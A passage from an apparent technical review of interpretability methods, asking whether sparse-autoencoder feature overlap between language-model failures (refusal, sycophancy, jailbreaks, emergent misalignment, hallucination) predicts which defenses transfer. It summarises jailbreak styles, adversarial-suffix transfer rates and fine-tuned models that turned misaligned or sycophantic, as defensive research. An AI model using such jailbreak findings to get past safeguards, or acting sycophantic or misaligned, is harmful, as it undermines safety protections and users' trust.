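Measurement error also limits how high the overlap can realistically be. Suppose a failure uses 50 features and a researcher measures it twice, with different prompts. Each measurement lists 50 features, but only 25 of them are genuine. If the two measurements miss genuine features independently, each of the 25 on the first list has a 50% chance of being on the second. The lists then share about 12 features, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.14. A researcher who found that overlap between two differently named failures might call them largely separate, even though here both lists come from the same failure.

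Measurements do miss features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. Features that looked meaningful on their strongest examples could drop out when the text was reworded without changing its meaning. This happened mostly to rare features, and could be predicted from how close the feature was to the cut-off. A researcher's own cut-off at rank k creates the same problem, because features just above and below it have similar scores and a new set of prompts can swap them. The steering results of Liu and colleagues suggest that features below the cut-off may matter too.

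Research on gene activity shows how little two lists can overlap even when they have the same target. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer data sets into one of 1,372 samples, drew random subsets, and listed the 100 genes most strongly linked to survival in each. Two lists shared an average of 1.33% of their genes when the subsets had 100 samples, and 16.56% when they had 600. The second figure is higher than separate groups of patients would give, because two subsets of 600 from the same 1,372 samples have many patients in common.

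The lists differed, but predictions based on different subsets mostly agreed. Classifiers trained on different sets of 100 patients gave the same forecast for 83.3% of new patients, and those trained on sets of 500 agreed on 96.5%. The genes for these classifiers were selected by a slightly different rule, so the figures don't describe the same top-100 lists discussed above. Kim explains the agreement by noting that many genes vary together, so different lists can carry the same information. Different lists of SAE features could also do this if the features split one concept among them. Even the best classifiers were wrong for about a third of the patients, so high agreement didn't mean high accuracy.

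### Correcting for unreliable measurement

If a researcher measures each failure twice, the ceiling also allows a correction. Suppose failure A uses T_A features, failure B uses T_B, and they have C in common. A measurement finds each of A's features with probability r_A and each of B's with probability r_B. The expected numbers of shared features are then

A with B: r_A r_B C

A with A: r_A² T_A

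B with B: r_B² T_B

Dividing the first number by the square root of the product of the other two gives

C / √(T_A T_B)

so the detection rates cancel. Suppose that both failures use 50 features, that 20 of these are common to both, and that every measurement finds half. Lists for A and B then share 5 features, while two lists for the same failure share 12.5. The ratio is 0.4, which is the correct 20 out of 50. With 50 features on each list, the uncorrected Jaccard overlap is only 5/95, or 0.05. A researcher should subtract the chance level from all three counts first.

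The correction divides the observed overlap, so an overlap of zero stays zero. The expected overlap could still be as high as 3, because a count with an average of 3 comes out at zero about 5% of the time. In the same example, an expected overlap of 3 corresponds to 12 common features. Two failures could therefore have nearly a quarter of their features in common and still show no overlap in a single comparison.

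The formula also assumes that measurement errors are independent, which they often aren't. If both measurements of A use the same template, features for its wording will appear on both lists and raise the ceiling, so the corrected overlap will be too low. Some features are also easier to detect than others. If the shared features are the strong ones that every measurement finds, the result overstates the share of features that the failures have in common, although these may be the features that matter most. The easiest way to measure a ceiling is to split one set of prompts in half, but this somewhat underestimates the ceiling for the full set because each half gives a noisier list.

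### Testing which features are genuine

If spurious features lower the ceiling, removing them before the comparison should help. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method called knockoffs for this purpose. For each feature, the method generates an artificial one, its knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but carries no additional information about the behavior. A classifier then predicts the behavior from the real and artificial features together. Each real feature receives a score

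W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a spurious feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. The method selects all features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, no more than 10% of the selected features should be spurious on average.

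Enkhbayar tested the method on the sentiment of film reviews, using Pythia-70M, a small open model. In an SAE with 32,768 features, 129 of the 512 most active passed the filter. One of the highest-scoring features was active on 74% of the reviews and another on only 5%, so a feature did not have to fire often to be useful. In the later study of insecure code with warnings, Enkhbayar applied the same filter to 47 highly active features, and 11 passed. If two lists of 47 features shared only these 11, their Jaccard overlap would be 11/83, or 0.13.

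Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the film-review features are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A genuine feature can fail the test because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The 10% guarantee is also less firm than it sounds, because it requires knockoffs that match the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero.

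The filter also selects either no features or at least ten, because with q = 0.1 the numerator of the fraction is at least 1, so the denominator must be at least 10. The 11 features it selected for insecure code are close to the fewest it can select if it selects any. If a failure depended on only three features, the filter could not select just those three at this level, however strong they were.

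Redundancy is the more serious problem for comparisons between failures. The test measures whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so two near-duplicates can make each other look unnecessary. If two failures use the same pair of near-duplicates, the filter might keep one for the first failure and the other for the second. Filtering would then lower the overlap even though the failures share a mechanism. Testing clusters of similar features, rather than individual ones, would reduce this risk.

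### Refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3.1

These baselines are meant to help interpret results like those of an informal study published online in July 2026. The study compared the SAE features behind refusal and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a first step towards suppressing sycophancy without affecting refusal. It found no shared features at any layer for which it lists results, and concludes that the two behaviors do not share SAE features in the residual stream.

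To find refusal features, the study contrasted harmful requests with harmless instructions. For sycophancy, it used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with high confidence, and contrasted each with a version stating that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. At each layer from 7 to 25, it kept the features whose decoder vectors were closely aligned with the difference in means. It then scored these features with integrated gradients, which attributes changes in the output to a feature by adding up its estimated effect as its activation moves from one side of the contrast to the other. The study kept at most ten features per behavior, each with an attribution of at least 0.01.

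Few features met that threshold. The study gives counts for eleven layers, and at six of them at least one list was empty, so the overlap could only be zero. At layer 13 both lists were empty, which leaves the Jaccard overlap undefined (0/0), although the study records it as zero. These are the other five layers, with the largest number of features the lists could have shared and the number expected by uniform chance in an SAE of 32,768 features:

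| Layer | Refusal features | Sycophancy features | Maximum possible sharing | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.0001 |

Across all these layers, the lists could have shared at most nine features, and chance alone would produce an average overlap of 0.0016 features. Two unrelated behaviors would therefore show no overlap more than 99.8% of the time. The study reports the same result for lists of up to 5 and up to 20 features, but the limit of 20 adds no evidence at the listed layers. All the lists there had fewer than ten features, so raising the limit to 20 could not change them.

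The preselection also limits which features the lists could share, because a feature had to be closely aligned with both differences in means to appear on both. Suppose each filter kept 1% of the dictionary, or 328 features. If the filters were unrelated, about three features would pass both, and no other feature could be shared, however strongly it affected the two behaviors. Comparing the lists is therefore partly a comparison of the two difference-in-means directions.

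The measurements are also open to doubt. The SAEs came from the base version of Llama 3.1, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests, so they may represent refusal incompletely. They did recover four features that earlier work had linked to refusal, which gives the refusal measurement some support. The sycophancy features have less. The strongest one was about ten times as active at the point of decision when the misleading sentence was present, but it also fired on logical and mathematical notation. The study compared questions with and without social pressure, rather than answers in which the model gave in or resisted, so some of the features may track the pressure itself. It did not repeat either measurement with other prompts, so we don't know how much two measurements of the same failure would overlap.

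If one powerful feature drove both behaviors, as the "provocative" feature did for misalignment and undue validation, it would probably have appeared on both lists at layer 9 or 10. Its absence is some evidence against such a feature, at least among features that passed the alignment filter. The absence is little evidence against weaker shared features, or against a common direction that the SAE splits across several features.

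The difference in depth is more informative than the empty overlaps. The strongest refusal features appeared around layer 11, and the strongest sycophancy features around layer 18. This suggests that the model does much of its computation for the two behaviors at different stages. The stages may still be linked, because layer 18's activations depend on layer 11's. Counting shared features cannot reveal a link between the two layers, because each has its own SAE. Ablating the refusal features at layer 11 and measuring the sycophancy features at layer 18 would show whether there is one.

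## Whether the same features return in a second training run

The study of refusal and sycophancy used a single SAE at each layer. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different features, so an overlap found in one SAE may not appear in another.

### How many features recur

Each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. Suppose feature 1 has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with features X and Y of the second SAE, while feature 2 has 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing 1 with X and 2 with Y gives a total of 1.0, while pairing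 1 with Y and 2 with X gives 1.65. The algorithm therefore chooses the second pairing, even though feature 1 is closer to X.

They ran the algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their features, even though they were trained on the same data in the same order. Two SAEs with 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched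 to it in another SAE was almost unrelated.

Even a shared feature may not do the same thing in both SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* gives a formula for how much the contributions of two matched features differ, relative to the size of the first:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

To pass the study's test, a pair of features must have an error of at most 0.25. However strong the second feature's activations are relative to the first's, the error can't be lower than 1 − c²ρ², where c is the cosine between the decoder vectors and ρ is the cosine between the activation profiles. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the features always fire together. In one of the study's image models, 208 of 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed a similar test at the model's output.

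### Why estimates differ

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the share of features that recurred, while longer training increased it. Features recurred more often in ReLU SAEs, which penalize total activation, than in TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred, which Paulo and Belrose attribute to those studies' smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs.

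The type of SAE is probably the more important difference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found similar features across seeds in ReLU SAEs that began with 46,080 features, about 26,000 of which remained in use. In SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output, the features differed greatly between seeds, which suggests that many different sets of features can produce nearly the same output.

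The evidence is mixed on whether features recur less often in larger dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features recurred in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest also allowed twice as many active features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent trend. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share that almost never recurred fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at one layer of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at one layer of Pythia-160M.

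More training data makes features more reproducible, even after the usual quality scores have stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that features will return in a second run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features almost never recurred even after 10 billion tokens.

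Researchers who use public SAEs often can't check whether the same features return in a second training run. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Agreement between two of these SAEs may partly reflect their shared seed, so finding the same overlap between failures in several of them doesn't replace repeating the comparison with independent seeds.

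### What a new seed can change

Researchers usually compare two failures within one SAE, so seed variation doesn't by itself lower the overlap between them. It would lower the overlap if they measured each failure in a different SAE. Suppose two failures use the same 50 features, but only 42% of these have a counterpart in the second SAE. The lists would then match on 21 features, for a Jaccard overlap of 21/79, or 0.27.

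The overlap measured in one SAE depends on which of many possible dictionaries training produced. Suppose two failures shift the model's activations within the same plane, A at 20° from the horizontal and B at 70°. One SAE may have a horizontal feature and a vertical one, in which case both failures use both features and their overlap is 1. Another may have one feature at 20° and one at 70°, in which case each failure uses a different feature and their overlap is 0. Both dictionaries reconstruct both shifts exactly, and the shifts are 50° apart in either case.

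A penalty on total activation would favor the second dictionary, which represents a shift of length 1 with a total activation of 1, compared with 1.28 for the first. A TopK SAE that can use two features at once has no such penalty, so which dictionary it learns can depend on the random seed.

The studies of seed dependence measured how often features recur but not how much the overlap between two failures changes. Real overlaps may vary much less than in this example.

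### Do unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues offer the best reason to think this instability is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The average feature recurred in about 75% of them. Depending on the table, 45% to 52% of features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable.

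An experiment tested how much the two groups matter by removing either some stable features or four times as many unstable ones from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the larger number of unstable features made up for their lower frequency. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to track superficial patterns, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often tracked phrases and grammatical constructions.

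Stability also depends on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well.

Their other argument is about the subspaces that the features span. The decoder vectors of unstable features had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with 80% to 81% for an equal number of stable ones. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. This suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds often divide the same subspace into different features. But a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures on average 60% of a vector's squared length, so agreement between such large subspaces is weak evidence unless it also holds for far fewer directions.

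Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true features, 80 could point in any direction and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds all recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features learned for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time, although they occupied a similar subspace in each run. The experiment shows that crowding in a small subspace can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

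These findings support a claim of low overlap if both failures' lists consist mainly of stable features. Nearly every dictionary would contain those features, so the overlap should stay low as long as the selection method also picks them each time. The claim is also stronger if the unstable features of the two failures lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, because a new SAE could divide one subspace differently without producing features from the other.

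The findings weaken the claim if unstable features from both failures lie in the same subspace. Whether the two failures have separate or shared features could then depend on the seed, as in the example of the plane. The recurrence of the subspace weakens the claim further, because it suggests that the failures share something the feature count can miss.

Unstable features can still matter in safety comparisons. Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects on ordinary text, where a backdoor's trigger would almost never appear. A feature that detects a rare trigger word could be essential to the attack but barely affect that average, and such narrow, rarely active features tend to be unstable. Stable features can also mislead, because SAEs trained with the same settings may split a general feature in the same way every time.

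### When the most important features are the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features in a top-k set can be much less likely to recur in a second training run than features in the dictionary as a whole. They ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they removed each one. In five of the ten models they studied, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred when the autoencoder was retrained with a new seed, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

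This doesn't contradict the removal experiment in GPT-2, which drew features at random from the stable and unstable groups. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found that important ones were slightly more likely to recur. The problem was with the features ranked most important, which are the ones researchers usually examine.

The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put at least 93% of the variance in these five models along one direction, p. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of p, and q is a direction perpendicular to p. An SAE can represent this activation with one feature along p at strength 10, or with two features, (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, each at strength 7.07, so that their q parts cancel. TopK training can produce either solution, depending on the seed. Removing the first of the two features leaves 5p − 5q. The model then receives a large component along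 q that the original activation lacked, which makes the feature look very important.

When Delisle and Tan removed p from the SAE's input and added it back after the reconstruction, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Adding a penalty on total activation to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 also raised the share, from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. In the example, the single feature has a total activation of 10 and the pair has 14.1, so the penalty favors the single feature. This probably partly explains why ReLU SAEs are more stable. The two Gemma 2 models did not have the problem, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 features recurred without a correction.

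Features that are active whatever the model is doing could raise the overlap between two failures. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE reduces this risk.

### The case for reporting consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure whether SAEs trained from different seeds agree. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best pairing and then averages the absolute cosines:

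PW-MCC = (|cos(d₁, d′₁)| + ... + |cos(d_m, d′_m)|) / m

Here d_i and d′_i are the decoder vectors of the i-th matched pair. Identical dictionaries score 1, whatever the order of their features.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. The rarest features had an average cosine of 0.514 with their partners, and the most common features averaged 0.964. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines and 8.3 for those with the highest.

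Song and colleagues conclude that high consistency is achievable, but they chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so a typical SAE may score lower. PW-MCC is also an average cosine across feature pairs, not the percentage of features that recur. A score of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, in which case all pass the 0.7 threshold, or that 60% have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.5, in which case only 60% pass.

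Two SAEs can have low consistency even when both have found the right features. In artificial data with 80 true features, an SAE with 160 features recovered the true ones well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two such SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77. The extra features gave each SAE several good ways to represent the same true feature.

Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention in *Ablating Archetypes* that the results may differ because the SAEs had different numbers of dead features. A dead feature never fires, so training hardly moves it from its random starting point and it rarely has a close match in another run. Counting dead features can therefore make an SAE look less consistent than its working features are.

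Brzozowski and Chung also show how a high score can be misleading. Archetypal SAEs, which build their decoder vectors from averages of real activations, got their reputation for stability from runs that started with identical decoder vectors. When they gave each run a random start, the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between a feature and its nearest counterpart was about 0.35 after training, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

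### Training more stable SAEs

One option is to choose a more stable type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with about 60 active features per token. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features.

| SAE type | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
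|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The more stable types of sparse autoencoder reconstruct the model's activations less accurately, so comparing failures with them leaves out more of what the model represents.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAEs they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features in use, so the number of recurring features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that training a smaller dictionary would achieve much of the same benefit.

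*Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1. This constraint made both ReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B more consistent across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from features that had recurred across many SAEs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Building it requires training several SAEs first, but checking an overlap across seeds requires those anyway.

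### Repeating a comparison across seeds

To check whether a low overlap depends on the seed, a researcher can train several SAEs with the same settings but different starting weights and data orders. Each should be trained on enough data for its features to settle, which avoids unnecessary variation in the results. The researcher then selects the features for both failures again in each SAE and reports every overlap, not just the average. They should also recalculate the chance level and same-failure ceiling for each SAE, because both can change.

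Five seeds are a reasonable start, but a low overlap in all five can't rule out a high overlap in many other dictionaries. If 45% of all possible dictionaries would show a high overlap, five random ones would still all show a low overlap about 5% of the time. With twenty seeds, the chance of missing the high overlap is about 5% when 14% of dictionaries would show it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends reporting stability across seeds but notes that combining seeds takes more computation.

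The next step is to repeat the comparison with only the stable features and report how many features this removes from each list. If it removes most of them, the remaining overlap describes only a small part of the failure. Even a feature that appears in all five SAEs may not be very stable. If a feature found in one SAE has an 80% chance of appearing in each of the others, it will appear in all of the other four 41% of the time.

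Finally, the researcher can compare the subspaces associated with the two failures. For each failure, they collect the decoder vectors of its listed features from all the SAEs and find the few directions that account for most of them. These directions define the failure's subspace. The researcher then compares the two subspaces, using pairs of unrelated behaviors as a baseline. In the example of the plane, the vectors collected from the two SAEs span the whole plane for both failures, even though the second SAE alone shows no overlap. If the overlap is low in every SAE and the subspaces are no more alike than those of unrelated behaviors, the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the result. If the subspaces are much more alike than the baseline, the low overlap may only reflect how the SAEs divide a subspace that both failures use.

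## Whether feature overlap tracks the transfer of defenses

A low overlap, even if it recurs with every seed, matters to a developer only if it predicts which defenses will transfer. Testing this requires measuring, for the same pair of failures, how much they share inside the model and how much a defense built for one reduces the other. Few studies measure both, and of those, some compare SAE features while others compare larger parts of the model, such as attention heads.

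### Shared experts, uneven protection

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Liang and colleagues looked for the experts involved in jailbreaks in OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts. They paired harmful requests that the model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered, and scored each expert by

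Δ = P(active on the jailbreak) − P(active on the refused request)

They then trained only the highest-scoring experts to refuse and adjusted the router to handle jailbroken requests more like plain ones. In the repaired model, restoring those experts to their original weights reduced the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 92%.

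The study covers three kinds of jailbreak, which scramble the text of a request, embed it in a story or argue for it persuasively. The lists of experts for different kinds had Jaccard overlaps of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.07 by uniform chance. Liang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks share some experts, and that this is why repairing the experts for one kind gives partial protection against the others. These are the shares of jailbreaks that OLMoE answered harmlessly:

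| Repaired against | Scrambling | Story | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Scrambling | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| Story | 38% | 100% | 16% |
| Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% |

Protection against a different kind of jailbreak rose in only two of the six cases and fell in four. With 100 test requests, changes of less than 10 percentage points could easily be noise, so the only clear transfer is from persuasion to stories, a gain of 48 points. There was no transfer from stories to persuasion. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict a difference between them.

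The amount of transfer didn't follow the amount of overlap either. Scrambling and stories had the highest overlap (0.38), but their gains in the two directions nearly canceled out. On a second set of harmful requests, protection rose in five of the six cases, by up to 33 points. The average gain on that set was 13 to 16 points for all three pairs, regardless of their overlap.

A control experiment casts more doubt on the explanation. If repairing shared experts caused the transfer, repairing random experts should produce less transfer, but it produced far more. After Liang and colleagues trained random experts against scrambling, the model answered 96% of the story jailbreaks and 84% of the persuasion jailbreaks harmlessly. However, it also refused 34% of harmless requests, compared with 12% after the targeted repair. Training random experts against stories also protected well against the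 other jailbreaks, but the model had largely learned to refuse, rejecting 84% of harmless requests.

The overlap may also be less remarkable than it looks. Depending on the jailbreak, 86% to 96% of the experts chosen for training were in the first four layers, which contain only 256 experts. Two unrelated lists of 128 experts, each with 90% of its experts in those layers, would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.26. Liang and colleagues also describe a ranking, averaged over many batches of prompts, that spreads the experts almost evenly over all 16 layers. For that ranking, 0.07 is a reasonable estimate of the overlap expected by chance. If the reported overlaps come from the lists used for training, most of the overlap could be due to the concentration of experts in early layers.

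### Attention heads in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can produce it in the same model with different training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports.

For each of the three models, the misalignment direction was the average difference between the activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Copying the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original showed how far each head turned the activation at layer 23 toward that direction. Of the 368 heads in earlier layers, three were among the top five for all three models. Three random lists of five would have an average of 0.0009 heads in common. Some of this agreement could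 come from heads that strongly influence layer 23 after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a model fine-tuned on harmless advice would test that.

To check that the heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while it wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

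| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

For each model, the top five heads did better than all ten random sets tried. But each model had its own top five, so the method working on all three models doesn't show that a defense fitted to one transfers to another.

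Another experiment comes closer to testing transfer. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the three shared heads in one misaligned model with those from another, then measured how strongly the model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. They calculated

recovery = (donor − original) / (own − original)

where each term is the preference for the misaligned answer when the three heads' outputs come from the donor, from the original model or from the misaligned model itself. A recovery of 1 means that the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own. The averages for the six combinations ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads were at least partly interchangeable.

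As with the experts, the result depended on the direction of transfer. Heads from the medical model recovered 0.59 of the effect in the financial model, while heads from the financial model recovered 1.10 in the medical one. Both head experiments used only nine prompts, and all the fixed answers came from the medical model. They also don't show what would happen if a developer replaced the five heads chosen for the financial model in the medical one, which would directly test a fitted defense.

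### Persona features, common and specific

OpenAI's June 2025 study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared SAE features in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice and insecure code. One feature, called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model. Other features varied with the training data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

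There is also evidence that different features can produce different failures. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could make it state falsehoods. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and a feature that promotes absurd answers was more active in them.

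Distinct feature patterns do not show that each failure needs its own defense. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of features, yet 35 steps of training on correct health advice cut its misalignment score to 0.5%. Training on secure code cut it to 0.1%. After the health training, the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The defense therefore transferred to the broad misalignment but only partly to the narrow behavior that had caused it.

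The shared feature may explain the transfer, though the study didn't test whether retraining on health advice worked by suppressing that feature. The selection method also favored shared features, because it ranked features by their average increase across nine misaligned models. A feature that rose sharply in only one model was therefore less likely to be selected.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* shows that a failure can also persist when a defense targets features known to promote it. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and prioritized features that had changed in several of these domains. Suppressing one such feature in Gemma 2 9B, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, cut misaligned answers to around 1% in all three domains. But suppressing the features that most effectively made Gemma 2 and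 Qwen2.5 misbehave did not reliably restore good behavior across domains.

Strengthening features that misalignment had weakened reduced misalignment about as much as suppressing the features that promoted it. After medical fine-tuning, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Strengthening such features usually helped in other domains too.

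### Adversarial suffixes

Adversarial suffixes are strings that an automated search adds to a harmful request to make a model comply. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) compared the SAE features most active on suffixes found using different models. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.36, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. They think this overlap explains why a suffix found on one model can work on another.

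Saiyed and colleagues measured the transfer of attacks between models rather than of defenses between failures, and that transfer was weak. For one search method, the median success rate was 55% on the model the suffix was made for but only 8.75% on other models. For the other method, the rates were 19.35% and 15.25%. They don't compare the overlap for each pair of models with the attack's success between them, so the averages don't show that suffixes with more features in common transfer better.

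### Hallucinations and jailbreaks

Failures that researchers usually treat as unrelated can also share a defense. In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models that accept images as well as text. They tested two methods against hallucination, OPERA and VCD, on jailbreaks that use images, and tested two jailbreak defenses on questions that often cause hallucinations. These are results for LLaVA-1.5 with one of the two jailbreaks and one of the two sets of questions:

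| Method | Designed against | Jailbreak success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.2% | 19.6% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 34.8% | 42.8% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 30.6% | 35.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 36.4% | 32.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 27.8% | 30.2% |

On both models and against both jailbreaks, the hallucination methods did better than Goal Prioritization and slightly to moderately worse than AdaShield-Static. Transfer in the other direction was smaller but consistent. The jailbreak defenses raised the share of correct answers by 10.6 to 15.2 points, compared with 16 to 26 points for the hallucination methods.

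For these methods, then, hallucinations and jailbreaks are not independent in the practical sense. But Jin and colleagues did not measure SAE features, so the two failures might share most of their features or none, and the experiment does not show that defenses transfer despite low overlap. The results are evidence against assuming that failures with different names need different defenses, but they leave open whether failures with separate mechanisms can share a defense.

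Jin and colleagues argue that the two failures share a mechanism. They defined a loss for each failure and found that the gradients had cosine similarities above 0.93. However, their loss for hallucination only measures how strongly the model's attention concentrates on a chosen token, which is at best a rough proxy for hallucination. They also ran this experiment without images, although the defenses were for failures involving images.

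The proof that the two losses converge is similarly limited. It assumes that attention concentrates entirely on one token and the output on one word, which makes both losses approach the same value. It also requires the weight on one term of the hallucination loss to approach zero, whereas the argument for similar gradients requires that weight to be large. The transfer results are better evidence of a connection than the theory is.

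### A defense that relied on position

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* presents a defense called CC-Delta, which seems to show that one set of SAE features can stop many jailbreaks. CC-Delta compares the features active on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak template around it. It selects the features that shift consistently between the two, then adds the average shift back while the model runs, to bring the activations closer to those for the plain request.

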